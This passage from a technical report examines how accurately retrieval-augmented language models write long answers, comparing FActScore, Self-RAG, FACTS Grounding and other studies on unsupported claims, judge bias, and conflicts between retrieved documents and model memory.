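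ChatGPT's judgments changed greatly when it was given passages. Without them, it accepted 90% of the facts in its own biographies, while human annotators found only 58% supported. The paper's headline error rate of under 2% requires using Inst-LLaMA with the word check to evaluate InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and ChatGPT with passages to evaluate PerplexityAI. Someone testing a new system wouldn't know which estimator to choose without some human labels, so Min and colleagues recommend running both.

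A small error in the overall score is also weak evidence that the individual judgments are correct. Random labels, for example, came within 7.5 points of InstructGPT's score because that score is near 50%.

Suppose a biography has 40 facts, 30 of them supported. One estimator wrongly rejects four supported facts and wrongly accepts four unsupported ones. These eight mistakes cancel out in the total, so its score is 75%, which is correct. Another estimator makes only three mistakes, but all three are unsupported facts it accepts, so its score is 82.5%. The first estimator scores the whole text more accurately, even though the second is more useful for finding errors in it.

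Similarly, of the two recommended estimators, the one that judged single facts better did not always give the better total. The researchers scored single judgments with F1, which combines the share of an estimator's rejections that were right with the share of unsupported facts that it rejected, and has a maximum of 100. ChatGPT with passages scored 87.5 on InstructGPT's biographies, 80.2 on ChatGPT's and 65.8 on PerplexityAI's. Inst-LLaMA with the word check scored lower on all three, at 83.2, 70.5 and 53.3. But the ChatGPT estimator mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts, which made its totals too high. Inst-LLaMA's mistakes cancelled out better for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, the two systems without search.

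The researchers examined 30 mistakes ChatGPT made as a judge. In 70% of them, the five passages contained no direct evidence for or against the fact. Showing that an actor did not appear in a film, for example, can require reading the whole page. In another 17%, other passages led ChatGPT to the wrong answer, but it answered correctly when given only the relevant one.

An estimator can still rank systems correctly if its errors are smaller than the differences between the systems' scores, or if the errors shift every score in the same direction. Both recommended estimators ranked the three systems correctly but narrowed some of the gaps. Human annotators scored PerplexityAI 13.2 points above ChatGPT. The gap was 7.2 points with ChatGPT as the judge and 2.9 with Inst-LLaMA and the word check.

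The choice of judge also changes the level of the scores. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt the estimator with freely downloadable models, using Olmo to split the texts and Gemma to check the facts. They rescored biographies that Min and colleagues had released. GPT-4's biographies scored 73.1% with ChatGPT as the judge, 59.9% with Inst-LLaMA and the word check, and 50.1% with the new estimator. Across ten models, the new scores correlated with both earlier sets at over 0.99, but models with similar scores can still change order. GPT-4 led ChatGPT by 1.5 points with ChatGPT as the judge but trailed it by half a point with Inst-LLaMA and the word check. A FActScore is therefore meaningful mainly in comparison with other scores from the same estimator, and even then a lead of a point or two is doubtful.

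### Reading Self-RAG's scores

Asai and colleagues scored Self-RAG's biographies of people from the larger set of 500, using the estimator with ChatGPT as the judge. They compared Self-RAG with models that wrote from memory and with models that received the top retrieved documents in the prompt.

| System | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 44.5 | 78.0 |
| Llama 2, 7B, trained on Self-RAG's requests and responses | – | 78.2 |
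| Self-RAG, 7B | – | 81.2 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 53.4 | 77.5 |
| Llama 2-chat, 13B | 55.9 | 79.9 |
| Self-RAG, 13B | – | 80.2 |

Retrieval accounts for about 91% of the 36.7-point gain. Giving documents to the plain 7-billion-parameter model added 33.5 points, and replacing it with Self-RAG added another 3.2. The proportion is almost the same for the larger models, where retrieval added 24.1 points and Self-RAG 2.7.

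Training on more examples of good answers explains little of Self-RAG's lead over plain Llama 2. With retrieval, a version of Llama 2 trained on Self-RAG's requests and responses, but without the passages or reflection tokens, scored only 0.2 points above plain Llama 2. The other three points of Self-RAG's lead must come from something else, such as learning to write from passages, choosing among drafts or writing shorter texts.

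The estimator's bias probably makes the gain from retrieval look smaller than it was. In the human study, ChatGPT as a judge overestimated the two systems without search by 5.1 and 6.8 points, but PerplexityAI, which uses search, by only 0.8. If it also overestimated Llama 2 without retrieval, the model's true score was below 44.5.

Self-RAG's own contribution is harder to establish. Its lead of 3.2 points cut the unsupported share from 22.0% to 18.8%, or by about one-seventh. Among the larger models, however, Llama 2-chat with ordinary retrieval came within 0.3 points of Self-RAG, though it had no reflection tokens and wrote only one draft. Meta had trained this version of Llama 2 for conversation, using data it did not release.

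Length may explain part of the lead. The smaller Self-RAG model scored a point higher than the larger one, and Asai and colleagues attribute such reversals to the smaller model's tendency to write shorter, more precisely grounded texts. Zhao and colleagues measured a four-point fall in longer biographies, so a difference in length could produce a lead of this size. Asai and colleagues don't make the same comparison with the other systems or report the number of facts per biography, so it's unclear whether Self-RAG scored higher because it was more accurate or because it wrote less.

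### The missing fifth

The estimator marked almost a fifth of the facts in Self-RAG's biographies as unsupported, even though Self-RAG retrieves documents and grades its own output. Some of these may not be errors by the generator.

Self-RAG's retriever searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while the estimator checked facts against one from April 2023. If someone ran a museum in 2018 and left in 2021, a sentence that calls them its director may count as unsupported even though it matches the retrieved passage. The 2018 copy can also lack an article on someone who became known later. Asai and colleagues found such gaps with PopQA's short questions and switched to a December 2020 copy for that test. For biographies, the article introductions from the web search were probably more recent, but Self-RAG could still choose an old passage for any sentence.

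Failed retrieval probably accounts for some of the rest. If the search returns a passage about a namesake, Self-RAG can write a sentence that the passage fully supports but the requested person's page doesn't. The estimator counts this as an unsupported fact.

The estimator also searches only the person's own page for evidence, so it can reject facts that another Wikipedia article supports. For PerplexityAI, the estimator's wrong rejections and wrong acceptances nearly cancelled out. If the same happened for Self-RAG, correcting these errors would hardly change its score. Some unsupported facts may also be true. Min and colleagues checked 30 from ChatGPT's biographies and found that three were. At that rate, true statements would account for about two of the 19 points Self-RAG lost, although a sample of 30 from another system is weak evidence.

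Shorter texts should have raised Self-RAG's score unless the length penalty applied. Asai and colleagues specify version 0.1.5 of the scoring program with its default options. If that version included the penalty, any biography with fewer than ten facts lost points even if every fact was supported.

The generator's own errors account for the rest, but Asai and colleagues did not measure how many there were. Retrieval quality varied from person to person in their biography test, so the unsupported fifth of the facts includes both retrieval and generation errors. Separating the two requires giving the generator a document known to be correct.

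## How much error remains when the correct document is supplied

FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024) tests models without a search step. The model receives one document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that can be answered from it, and an instruction to use no other source. It must write a long answer that the document fully supports, so any unsupported claim is a writing error.

### A full document and a long answer

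Human raters wrote the requests, which ask the model to answer questions about a document, summarize it or rewrite it. The documents come from fields such as finance, medicine and law. In one example, the document describes a robot that cleans skyscraper windows, and the user asks how such robots work and how they might affect human window cleaners. The raters avoided requests that call for creativity, expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning, so a model mainly has to read carefully and report what the document says.

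Judge models then pass or fail each answer as a whole. An answer passes only if it addresses the request and the document supports every claim that needs support. In the original version, the judges first rejected answers that missed the request and then checked support. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2, in which they check support first. The order doesn't affect the score, because an answer must pass both checks. Without the relevance check, a model could score well by being vague. For example, if asked for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, it could reply that wind is clean but has some challenges.

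Version 2 uses two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and averages the percentage of answers each one passes. The table compares some of the grounding scores with the same models' scores on short questions answered from parametric memory.

| Model | Long answers from a document (%) | Short answers from memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
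| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Even the best of these 2025 models failed on a quarter of its answers. The published score combines answers that made unsupported claims with answers that missed the request, so the share with unsupported claims may be somewhat lower.

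Recalling many facts and keeping to a document are evidently different abilities. OpenAI's o3 did slightly better than GPT-5 from memory but passed only about half as often when writing from a document. Gemini 2.5 Flash did far worse than Gemini 3 Pro from memory but just as well with a document. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. Some of the differences may reflect the judges, because models tend to rate their own output more highly and both judges come from model families near the top of the table. But o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 scored poorly even though one of the judges is also an OpenAI model.

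Scores also depend on the judging rules. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that tracks results on the test's 1,719 examples, lists 87.8% for a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Version 2 of the test later kept the same requests but changed the judges and revised their instructions. Under the new rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, which is 13.6 points lower. The preview may have differed from the model tested later, but stricter judging probably explains much of the drop.

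By March 25, 2026, GPT-5.2 led the public leaderboard with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). That is two points above December's best score.

### A short answer from a passage that contains it

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested much smaller models that can run on a phone or a cheap server. Pandey used 1,000 questions, half needing one fact and half needing several facts combined. For each question, a program searched a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia for a passage containing the text of the expected answer, and it found one for 756 questions.

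Four models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters then answered those questions with the passage supplied. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly, apart from capital letters, punctuation and articles such as "the". Pandey had also asked each model every question without a passage, which separated the questions the model could already answer from those it couldn't.

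| Model size (parameters) | Correct with the passage, among questions missed without it (%) | Correct with the passage, among questions answered correctly without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 360 million | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 10.0 | 43.0 |
| 3 billion | 12.8 | 54.4 |
| 7 billion | 14.6 | 58.4 |

With the passages supplied, the largest model still failed on 85% of the questions it had missed without them, and it gave wrong answers to 42% of the questions it had previously got right. Because it started with far more wrong answers than right ones, the passages produced a net gain of about four percentage points. The zero in the last column for the smallest model is based on only 11 questions.

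Pandey used a program to sort 2,588 failures. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 61% of the failures had no meaningful overlap with the passage. In another 24%, the model declined to answer or hedged. Across the models, 7% to 8% of failures were answers that partly matched or were correct but too wordy. Counting these as correct would raise the largest model's score on previously missed questions from 14.6% to about 21%.

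Telling the model to use the passages only if they helped barely raised its score. In a smaller trial by Pandey with ordinary search results, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 12.5% with this instruction, 12.0% with the standard one, and 19.5% with no passages. Pandey suggests that extra text may draw the model's attention away from the question, or that small models may rely too heavily on whatever comes first, but did not test these explanations.

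The failure rates probably overstate how badly these models read, because a passage can contain the expected answer without supporting it. If the question were when Marta Velling was born and the expected answer were 1951, a passage about a bridge that opened in 1951 would count as containing the answer. A passage may also contain only one of several facts that a question requires. A check like Joren and colleagues' test of sufficient context would have removed many of these doubtful cases. The loss of previously correct answers also results partly from the design, since those questions start at 100% and any change of wording can only lower the score.

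The study's answers are short, so it cannot show how often small models would add or alter facts in a biography. But it suggests that a small model without special training may write largely from memory even with a useful passage in its prompt. Self-RAG's generator was about as large as the biggest model in this study, but its training had included passages.

### Which stage causes the errors

Another approach is to run the whole system and trace each wrong answer to its cause. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) did this in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. Their system cuts documents into pieces, retrieves the pieces closest to the question, and reranks them to keep the best five. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, an open model from 2024, then writes the answer.

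The researchers ran the system on 3,108 English questions about invented companies, court cases and hospital records. GPT-4o judged 832 of the answers, or 27%, to be wrong. A program then assigned each error to a stage, attributing it to the generator if more than half of the pieces containing the needed information had reached the generator. The researchers also examined 406 of the errors by hand, confirmed 377, and assigned each to the earliest stage that had gone wrong.

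| Stage blamed | Program, original system | Program, improved system | Researchers, sample from the original system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting up documents | 239 | 88 | 77 |
| Retrieval | 262 | 130 | 161 |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 | 46 |
| Generation | 272 | 288 | 93 |
| All wrong answers | 832 | 534 | 377 |
| Generation's share | 33% | 54% | 25% |

In the improved system, Leung and colleagues split documents at sentence boundaries and passed more pieces to the generator. Wrong answers fell by more than a third, but the number attributed to the generator hardly changed, so the generator's share of errors rose to 54%. By the program's count, the generator caused errors in about 9% of all answers in both versions. That figure is more useful than the share for estimating how much error would remain with better search.

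The 9% figure is approximate. The program and the researchers assigned the error to the same stage in 58% of cases, and the program assigned errors to the generator more often than the researchers did. The program's rule can also assign an error to the generator when up to half of the needed pieces are missing, so some of these errors may come from incomplete retrieval. The researchers' rule has the opposite bias, since it never assigns an error to the generator if an earlier stage also failed.

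The program labelled 178 of the original system's 272 generation errors as misinterpretation, where the generator had the right text and misused it, and only 34 as fabricated content. In one numerical error, the system wrongly added two numbers from the documents and reported that a company had cut its liabilities by $50 million instead of $30 million. Leung and colleagues conclude that outright invention is less common in RAG than public discussion suggests. But the program's error-type labels matched the researchers' only 40% of the time. The prompt also asked for concise answers, which leave less room for padding than a biography does.

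### Error rates with web browsing

OpenAI has tested its models on biographies, but with live search instead of a supplied document. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it used the requests from FActScore and had o3 list the factual claims in each answer. Other runs of o3 then searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure.

In OpenAI's tests on requests for long factual answers, browsing cut the share of claims that were wrong from 3.7% to 1.0% for GPT-5 (the version that reasons before answering) and from 24.2% to 5.7% for o3, a reduction of about three-quarters for both models. On another set of such requests, about specific people, places and objects, GPT-5 with browsing had an error rate of 0.8%.

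Browsing does not guarantee correct retrieval, so the remaining 1.0% combines search errors with writing errors, as well as any mistakes by the grader.

OpenAI's figures also measure whether claims are true, whereas FActScore and FACTS Grounding measure whether a source supports them. So a true claim from the model's memory passes OpenAI's grader even if no page the model opened supports it. The 19% of unsupported facts in Self-RAG's biographies is therefore not directly comparable with GPT-5's 1.0%, although the gap is so large that the different measures probably don't explain all of it.

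Later system cards use different tests. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, gives results for typical ChatGPT requests instead of biographies. With browsing, fewer than 1% of claims were wrong in each of five subject areas, including law, finance and current events. For GPT-5.5 Instant, Claimer's *Public evidence library* records only relative improvements, such as 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) counts answers with errors in conversations that users had flagged as inaccurate. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually error-prone and that the rates should not be read as typical. GPT-6 Astra does better than its predecessor in the card, but the card has no figure equivalent to the 1.0%.

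### From wrong claims to wrong texts

Much of the gap between OpenAI's 1% error rate and a FACTS Grounding score near 70% comes from what each one measures. OpenAI's figure is the percentage of claims that are wrong, while in FACTS Grounding a single unsupported claim makes the whole answer fail.

If each claim has a probability $p$ of being wrong, and errors are independent, the probability that a text of $n$ claims contains at least one error is

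$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For a biography with 40 claims and an error rate of 1%, this gives a chance of at least one error of $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or about 33%. At o3's rate of 5.7%, the chance would be about 90%. Conversely, if the answers in FACTS Grounding had 40 claims each, a score of 69% would correspond to an error rate of about 0.9% per claim. With 20 claims each, the rate would be about 1.8%.

GPT-5's two results fit this calculation closely, since it failed 30.4% of the time on FACTS Grounding. The match is partly luck, because the tests use different requests, one checks whether claims are true while the other checks whether the document supports them, and the calculation assumes a response contains 40 claims.

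Errors may also cluster, which lowers the share of texts affected without changing the share of wrong claims. For example, at an error rate of 1%, 100 biographies of 40 claims each contain 40 wrong claims in total, whether these are spread across many biographies or concentrated in a few.

| How the 40 errors are distributed | Biographies with at least one error |
|---|---|
| Never more than one in a biography | 40 |
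| Independently | About 33 |
| In groups of four | 10 |
| All in one biography | 1 |

Errors could cluster in a few texts if a search returned the page of someone with the same name and the system wrote a whole biography from it. Obscure subjects can also produce clusters. Supplying the correct document removes the first cause, so the remaining errors may be spread more evenly across texts. In that case, many texts would still contain a mistake even if the claim error rate were low.

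OpenAI published error rates per claim and per answer for ordinary ChatGPT conversations with browsing. For GPT-5, 4.5% of claims were wrong, and answers averaged 7.2 correct claims. If errors were independent, about 29% of answers would contain at least one. OpenAI reported that 4.8% of answers contained a major error. Part of this gap exists because the per-answer rate counts only major errors, while the per-claim rate also includes minor ones. Errors may also be concentrated in a smaller number of answers.

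The error rates for claims and for answers can move in opposite directions. The news site AIGazine reported figures from the GPT-5.2 card showing that 1.1% of GPT-5's claims were wrong and 7.3% of its answers contained a major error. Compared with the August figures, the rate for claims had fallen by three-quarters and the rate for answers had risen by half. OpenAI may have changed the requests, the grader or the model between the two tests. To convert one rate into the other, we would need to know how long the answers were, how the errors were distributed and what counted as major.

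A judge's mistakes also add up over a long text. A judge that wrongly rejects 1% of supported claims will fail about a third of error-free 40-claim texts. Cheng and colleagues compared their two judges with human raters on 320 answers. The raters found about 79% of the answers fully supported, while the published accuracy figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 77% and GPT-5 passed 64%, for an average of 70%. If the judges are equally strict with newer models, a grounding score near 70% may correspond to a human score closer to 80%.

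## Statements that go beyond the retrieved passage

When Asai and colleagues asked Self-RAG for a biography of the Russian film-maker Sergei Bodrov, it retrieved a relevant two-sentence passage. The passage gives his full name, date of birth, occupations and role as president of the jury at the 2003 Moscow International Film Festival. Self-RAG's first sentence repeats the name, date and occupations, and the system graded it "fully supported". The model then output "continue", which means it keeps using the same passage, and wrote that Bodrov was born in Moscow. After another "continue", it wrote that he is the president of the Russian Guild of Film Producers. The passage mentions neither a birthplace nor a guild.

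The printed output shows no support grade for either addition, though it gives the biography the highest usefulness grade. Human annotators judged the biography only partially supported, but they marked the system's support grading as correct because the one sentence with a support grade was graded correctly. They compared the biography only with the passage, so their judgment doesn't establish whether the two additions are true.

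The words "Moscow" and "President" both appear in the passage, so the additions may partly repeat its wording. The model still added facts that the passage, though correct, does not contain.

### Why the generator does not stop where the passage stops

A language model has no separate step for deciding whether to copy a fact or recall one. It calculates a single set of probabilities for the next token $y_t$:

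$$p_\theta(y_t \mid x, d, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $d$ the passage, $y_{<t}$ the text so far, and $\theta$ the numbers set by training, which hold the model's parametric memory. The passage's words usually make the right token more likely if they contain the needed fact, but if the fact is missing, the generator still computes probabilities that add up to one and picks a token.

The invented passage about Marta Velling gives her year of birth but not her birthplace. After the words "Velling was born in", the passage makes "1951" more likely. After "Velling was born in the town of", the name of the town has to come from $\theta$ because the passage doesn't contain it. The model calculates the name in the same way whether it read about Velling in training or is picking a town that suits a botanist with such a name.

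The generator could avoid going beyond the retrieved passage by ending the text, since an end token is one of its options at every step. But biographies usually cover birthplace, education, career and awards, and a model trained on many of them will tend to continue in the same way, even after it has used everything in a two-sentence passage.

### When the document and memory disagree

Most experiments that test whether a model answers from the retrieved document or from its training use documents that contradict what the model learned, because researchers can then tell which source the answer came from. For example, if a document names the wrong director of a film and the model repeats that name, the answer came from the document.

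Earlier experiments of this kind reached opposite conclusions. In one, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in a passage. In another, they accepted fluent false passages about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that such results depend on the situation. The document's quality matters most when a model sees only a document, but if the model has already committed itself to an answer, the result depends on how well it knows the fact. The instructions can override both factors.

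Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The document supplied with each question was a single false sentence. The tests with explicit instructions used 100 questions. The table shows how often each model gave the document's false answer.

| Situation | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
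|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document alone | 98.4% | 99.1% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 84.7% |
| After the model had given its own answer | 84.0% | 85.1% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 72.5% |
| Told to use only the document | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Told to use its own knowledge | 6.1% | 7.6% | 11.8% | 70.8% | 50.6% |

A subject's fame mattered mainly after a model had committed to an answer. GPT-5.5 then followed the document on 94.6% of questions about obscure subjects but only 71.0% of those about famous ones.

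Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran a similar test on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. In 17 of the 31 models, memorised answers were also more common for countries that are mentioned more often in ordinary text, but this effect was absent in two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant had no consistent effect. On capitals, it raised the share of memorised answers by 41 percentage points in one model family and lowered it by 10 in another.

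Small changes to the prompt had larger effects. Having the model complete "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead of answering a question changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points, according to the paper's main text (its abstract gives 80). Putting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised how often one small model used the false statement from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same paragraph often had the opposite effect.

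Fouilhé and colleagues also measured the models' preference between the two answers at each layer, and found that the answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. They cite work showing that components that promote the document's answer can switch to promoting the one from memory when the conflict changes slightly. If so, an engineer could not turn memory off at any single place in the model.

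These experiments only partly explain the Bodrov biography, because a passage that omits a birthplace does not contradict the model's own answer. A model that always replaces its answer with a conflicting one from a document can still answer from memory when the document contains no answer.

### When the source has no answer

In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models disregard retrieved evidence. They split 4,500 medical and general questions into about 35,000 smaller ones. Three models, including GPT-4o mini, answered each smaller question in three ways: from the retrieved passages only, from both the passages and memory, and from memory alone.

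The researchers called evidence "overridden" when the search found relevant passages but the model succeeded only with the help of memory. This happened for 28.4% of the medical sub-questions and 42.3% of the general ones, while failed searches accounted for only 7.0% and 5.8%. The researchers concluded that models often ignore good evidence.

The study's figures for overridden evidence probably include many cases where the passages lacked the answer and the model supplied it from memory. The study judged relevance by similarity, and a passage can closely resemble a question without answering it. In the study's own worked example, the sub-question was which player from Oklahoma took part in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, an American football game. The best passage had a high similarity score of 0.82, but a separate check found no passage that supported the model's eventual answer. The model declined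 to answer when restricted to the passages, but named Billy Vessels, the expected player, when allowed to use memory. If the passages did not name him, the model did not override any evidence by giving that answer.

The experiment also shows why developers might want models to fill gaps. On general questions of medium difficulty, letting GPT-4o mini use its memory raised its score for word overlap with the expected answer from 0.50 to 0.70.

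A cleaner test uses questions whose answers are known to be missing from the source. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and gave the whole collection to three commercial RAG systems. They found that the collection lacked the answers to 18 questions, and they asked each system those questions three times, for 54 trials per system.

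| System | Model | Answered instead of declining | Correct among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 54 | 6 of 9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 12 of 54 | 6 of 12 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 53 of 54 | 33 of 53 |

Google's system answered almost every time, even though it was instructed to rely on the collection and given a phrase for declining. OpenAI's system had the same instructions and usually declined. CustomGPT.ai's system declined most often, although it had not been instructed to decline. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, an instruction to use only the document made every model repeat what the document said, but it is evidently harder to get a model to decline when the document has no answer.

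Across the three systems, 45 of the 74 answers without support in the source were correct, or 61%. On the full set of questions, the same systems were right 97% to 98% of the time when they answered. Unsupported answers were therefore far more likely to be wrong. Some of this large difference may be because the missing facts were unusually obscure, since even a page collected to answer the question did not contain them.

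The test is small, and its three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. The results for that company's system and OpenAI's differ by only one question, so only Google's result is clearly different from the others. Caution also reduced the number of questions CustomGPT.ai's system answered correctly. It declined 11.1% of all questions and answered 86.6% correctly, while Google's answered 96.8% correctly.

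Users can see when a system declines to answer a short question. In a biography, the system declines by leaving out a sentence, and a reader who sees no birthplace can't tell whether the system looked for one. A system that handles missing answers well when asked directly may therefore still add facts that aren't in the retrieved passage when it writes a biography, where no question prompts it to check for each fact.

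### Additions in long answers

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, studied paragraph-length answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They ran controlled comparisons of different models writing from the same documents, and of the same model writing from different documents. Annotators then checked nearly 4,000 sentences from the answers against the documents.

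The models were WebGPT, which OpenAI had trained to search the web and write from the results; the version of GPT-3.5 that Min and colleagues call InstructGPT; and a 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca. One set of documents came from WebGPT's searches and another from people who searched the web for the same questions.

| Model | Documents supplied | Supported | Partly supported | Not supported |
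|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | WebGPT's | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | WebGPT's | 85% | 4% | 11% |
| Alpaca | WebGPT's | 61% | 7% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | Found by people | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 22% | 8% | 70% |
| Alpaca | None | 23% | 6% | 71% |

With identical documents, the share of unsupported sentences ranged from 3% to 32%, depending on the generator. Of the three generators, only WebGPT was trained to write from documents. GPT-3.5 wrote almost twice as many unsupported sentences from documents that people had found as from those WebGPT had found. In a sample of 20 questions, the documents people found were sufficient for only half, while WebGPT's were sufficient for 85%. This is what we would expect if models use memory to fill gaps in the documents.

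For the last two rows, the annotators checked answers written without any documents against the documents WebGPT had found. Those documents supported more than a fifth of the sentences, even though the model had never seen them. Support therefore does not prove that a model used a document, because some sentences written from memory happen to agree with it.

Chen and colleagues also sorted 107 unsupported sentences by hand. Fifteen were annotation mistakes, and 50 came from answers whose documents did not address the question. The other 42 came from answers with relevant documents. Of these, 36 added facts that the documents did not mention, and six combined information from the documents incorrectly. One added fact was that people can buy shares from a broker or on an online trading platform. The documents explained how shares work but not where to buy them.

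Leung and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their error analysis, with many more misread documents than invented facts. But they examined only concise answers that were wrong, which excludes true additions. Chen and colleagues examined unsupported sentences in full paragraphs, including true ones such as the remark about brokers.

If additions come from a model's memory, it might be possible to trace them to its training data. Stolfo (2024), in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*, tried this with open models whose training data was at least partly available. For each sentence a model wrote, Stolfo searched the training data for the five most similar documents. A judge model then checked whether any of these, or any document in the prompt, supported the sentence.

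Stolfo found that many generated sentences were supported by neither the retrieved documents nor the model's pre-training data. In answers that contained at least one correct item, nearly half the sentences from Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model, were unsupported. The share was about a quarter for Falcon, the largest model tested, with 180 billion parameters. On two of the three question sets, Stolfo supplied documents known to contain the answer instead of retrieving them, and a substantial share of sentences still had no support.

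In one of these tests, the question was where in New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. Falcon correctly answered that the director, Adriana Trigiani, is based in Greenwich Village, but it added that she was born and raised in New York City, although she was born in Virginia. As in the Bodrov biography, the model added a birthplace that fits the rest of the text.

Stolfo's figures are probably somewhat too high. The judge checked one document at a time, so it could reject a sentence that correctly combined facts from two. The questions with supplied documents were designed to require such combinations. The search could also miss the relevant training document, and for Falcon it covered only a collection similar to its training data. But people who reviewed a sample agreed with the judge in 82% of cases, and in 98% of the cases where the judge found no support for a sentence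 from a correct answer.

What this report calls parametric memory produces both facts recalled from the training documents and statements that resemble those documents but appear in none of them. When the retrieved passage doesn't contain the needed information, the model may recall something true or produce a plausible guess, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

### Rare people and late sentences

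Min and colleagues found that accuracy fell towards the end of biographies for all three systems they tested. Zhao and colleagues' experiment did not support the idea that early errors cause this decline. Min and colleagues suggested that basic facts such as nationality and profession tend to come first, and that training data repeats them most often.

That explanation fits models that write from memory, but accuracy also fell for PerplexityAI, which had search. The explanation is incomplete for such a system because a retrieved passage can supply a fact that training data seldom mentions.

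Chen and colleagues found that information from early in the documents tended to appear early in the answer, as if the model worked through them in order. The pattern weakened but did not disappear when the researchers shuffled the documents. The last sentence of an answer was almost twice as likely to be unsupported as the others, and the difference was even larger in a separate set of answers from commercial search engines. The models may have used up the relevant material by then. Another possible cause is that closing sentences tend to draw general conclusions, which documents seldom state outright.

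Accuracy also depends on how well known the subject is. The supported share of ChatGPT's facts fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known. PerplexityAI's fell by half, and by 64% when a sentence counted only if everything in it was supported. Earlier studies of short questions had found that retrieval largely preserves accuracy on rare subjects, but a system asked for a biography can write more than a brief page contains.

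A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a biography has $n$ facts, of which $k$ come correctly from the retrieved page and the rest from memory. If each fact from memory has a probability $q$ of being supported, the expected factual precision is

$$\frac{k + q\,(n-k)}{n}$$

ChatGPT's scores without search give plausible values for $q$ of 0.8 for famous people and 0.16 for obscure ones. The other numbers in this example are invented. If a famous person's page supplies 30 of 40 facts, precision is $(30 + 8)/40$, or 95%. If an obscure person's page supplies 15 of 40, precision is $(15 + 4)/40$, or 47.5%. Precision falls by half even though the search found the right page both times and the system copied from it without error. If the system had stopped after the 15 facts on the obscure person's page, its precision would have been 100%.

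The same calculation predicts a decline within each text if the system uses the page first and its memory afterwards. Failed searches may also have contributed to PerplexityAI's decline, so the calculation does not show that short pages caused it.

Memory is less likely to have overridden correct passages about obscure people. Jeripity Venkata found that models followed a document over their memory more readily on obscure subjects than on famous ones. If biographies work the same way, a model should closely follow a passage about a little-known person until the passage has no more relevant information.

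### Whether a true addition is an error

Do Rosario and colleagues count every answer that lacks support in the source as a violation, even when it is correct. FACTS Grounding is equally strict. Companies often use RAG with private documents, such as contracts and medical records, whose contents a model cannot correctly recall from memory. Do Rosario and colleagues expect that a system that correctly fills gaps about public facts would invent details about these documents, though they did not test this. The strict standard also protects readers who want to check a text, because a true statement that appears in none of the cited documents takes as much effort to check as a false one, and readers cannot tell in advance which it is.

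The other view is that a text should be judged by whether it is true and useful, as in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 with browsing. Stolfo takes a position in between and counts a sentence as a hallucination only if neither the supplied documents nor the training data supports it. This definition allows a model to use what it learned in training. But training data contains errors, so a sentence it supports can still be false, and readers usually cannot search the data to check.

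The remark about buying shares from a broker supports the more lenient view because it is true, most readers could easily confirm it, and it improves the explanation. Mentioning the memoir that the passage on Marta Velling omits also supports this view, since it makes her biography more complete.

If users are told that the text comes from the documents provided, any addition makes that claim false, and an addition with a citation also misleads them about its source. If they just want an accurate biography, a true addition improves it. But the system would need a way to tell which additions are true, and the share that are true varies greatly with the subject. In the test with missing answers, 61% of the unsupported answers were correct, compared with a tenth of the unsupported statements about little-known people that Min and colleagues checked. Filling a gap from memory may be a reasonable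 risk for a famous subject, but a biography of an obscure person is usually better without the addition.

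## Statements that change what the passage says

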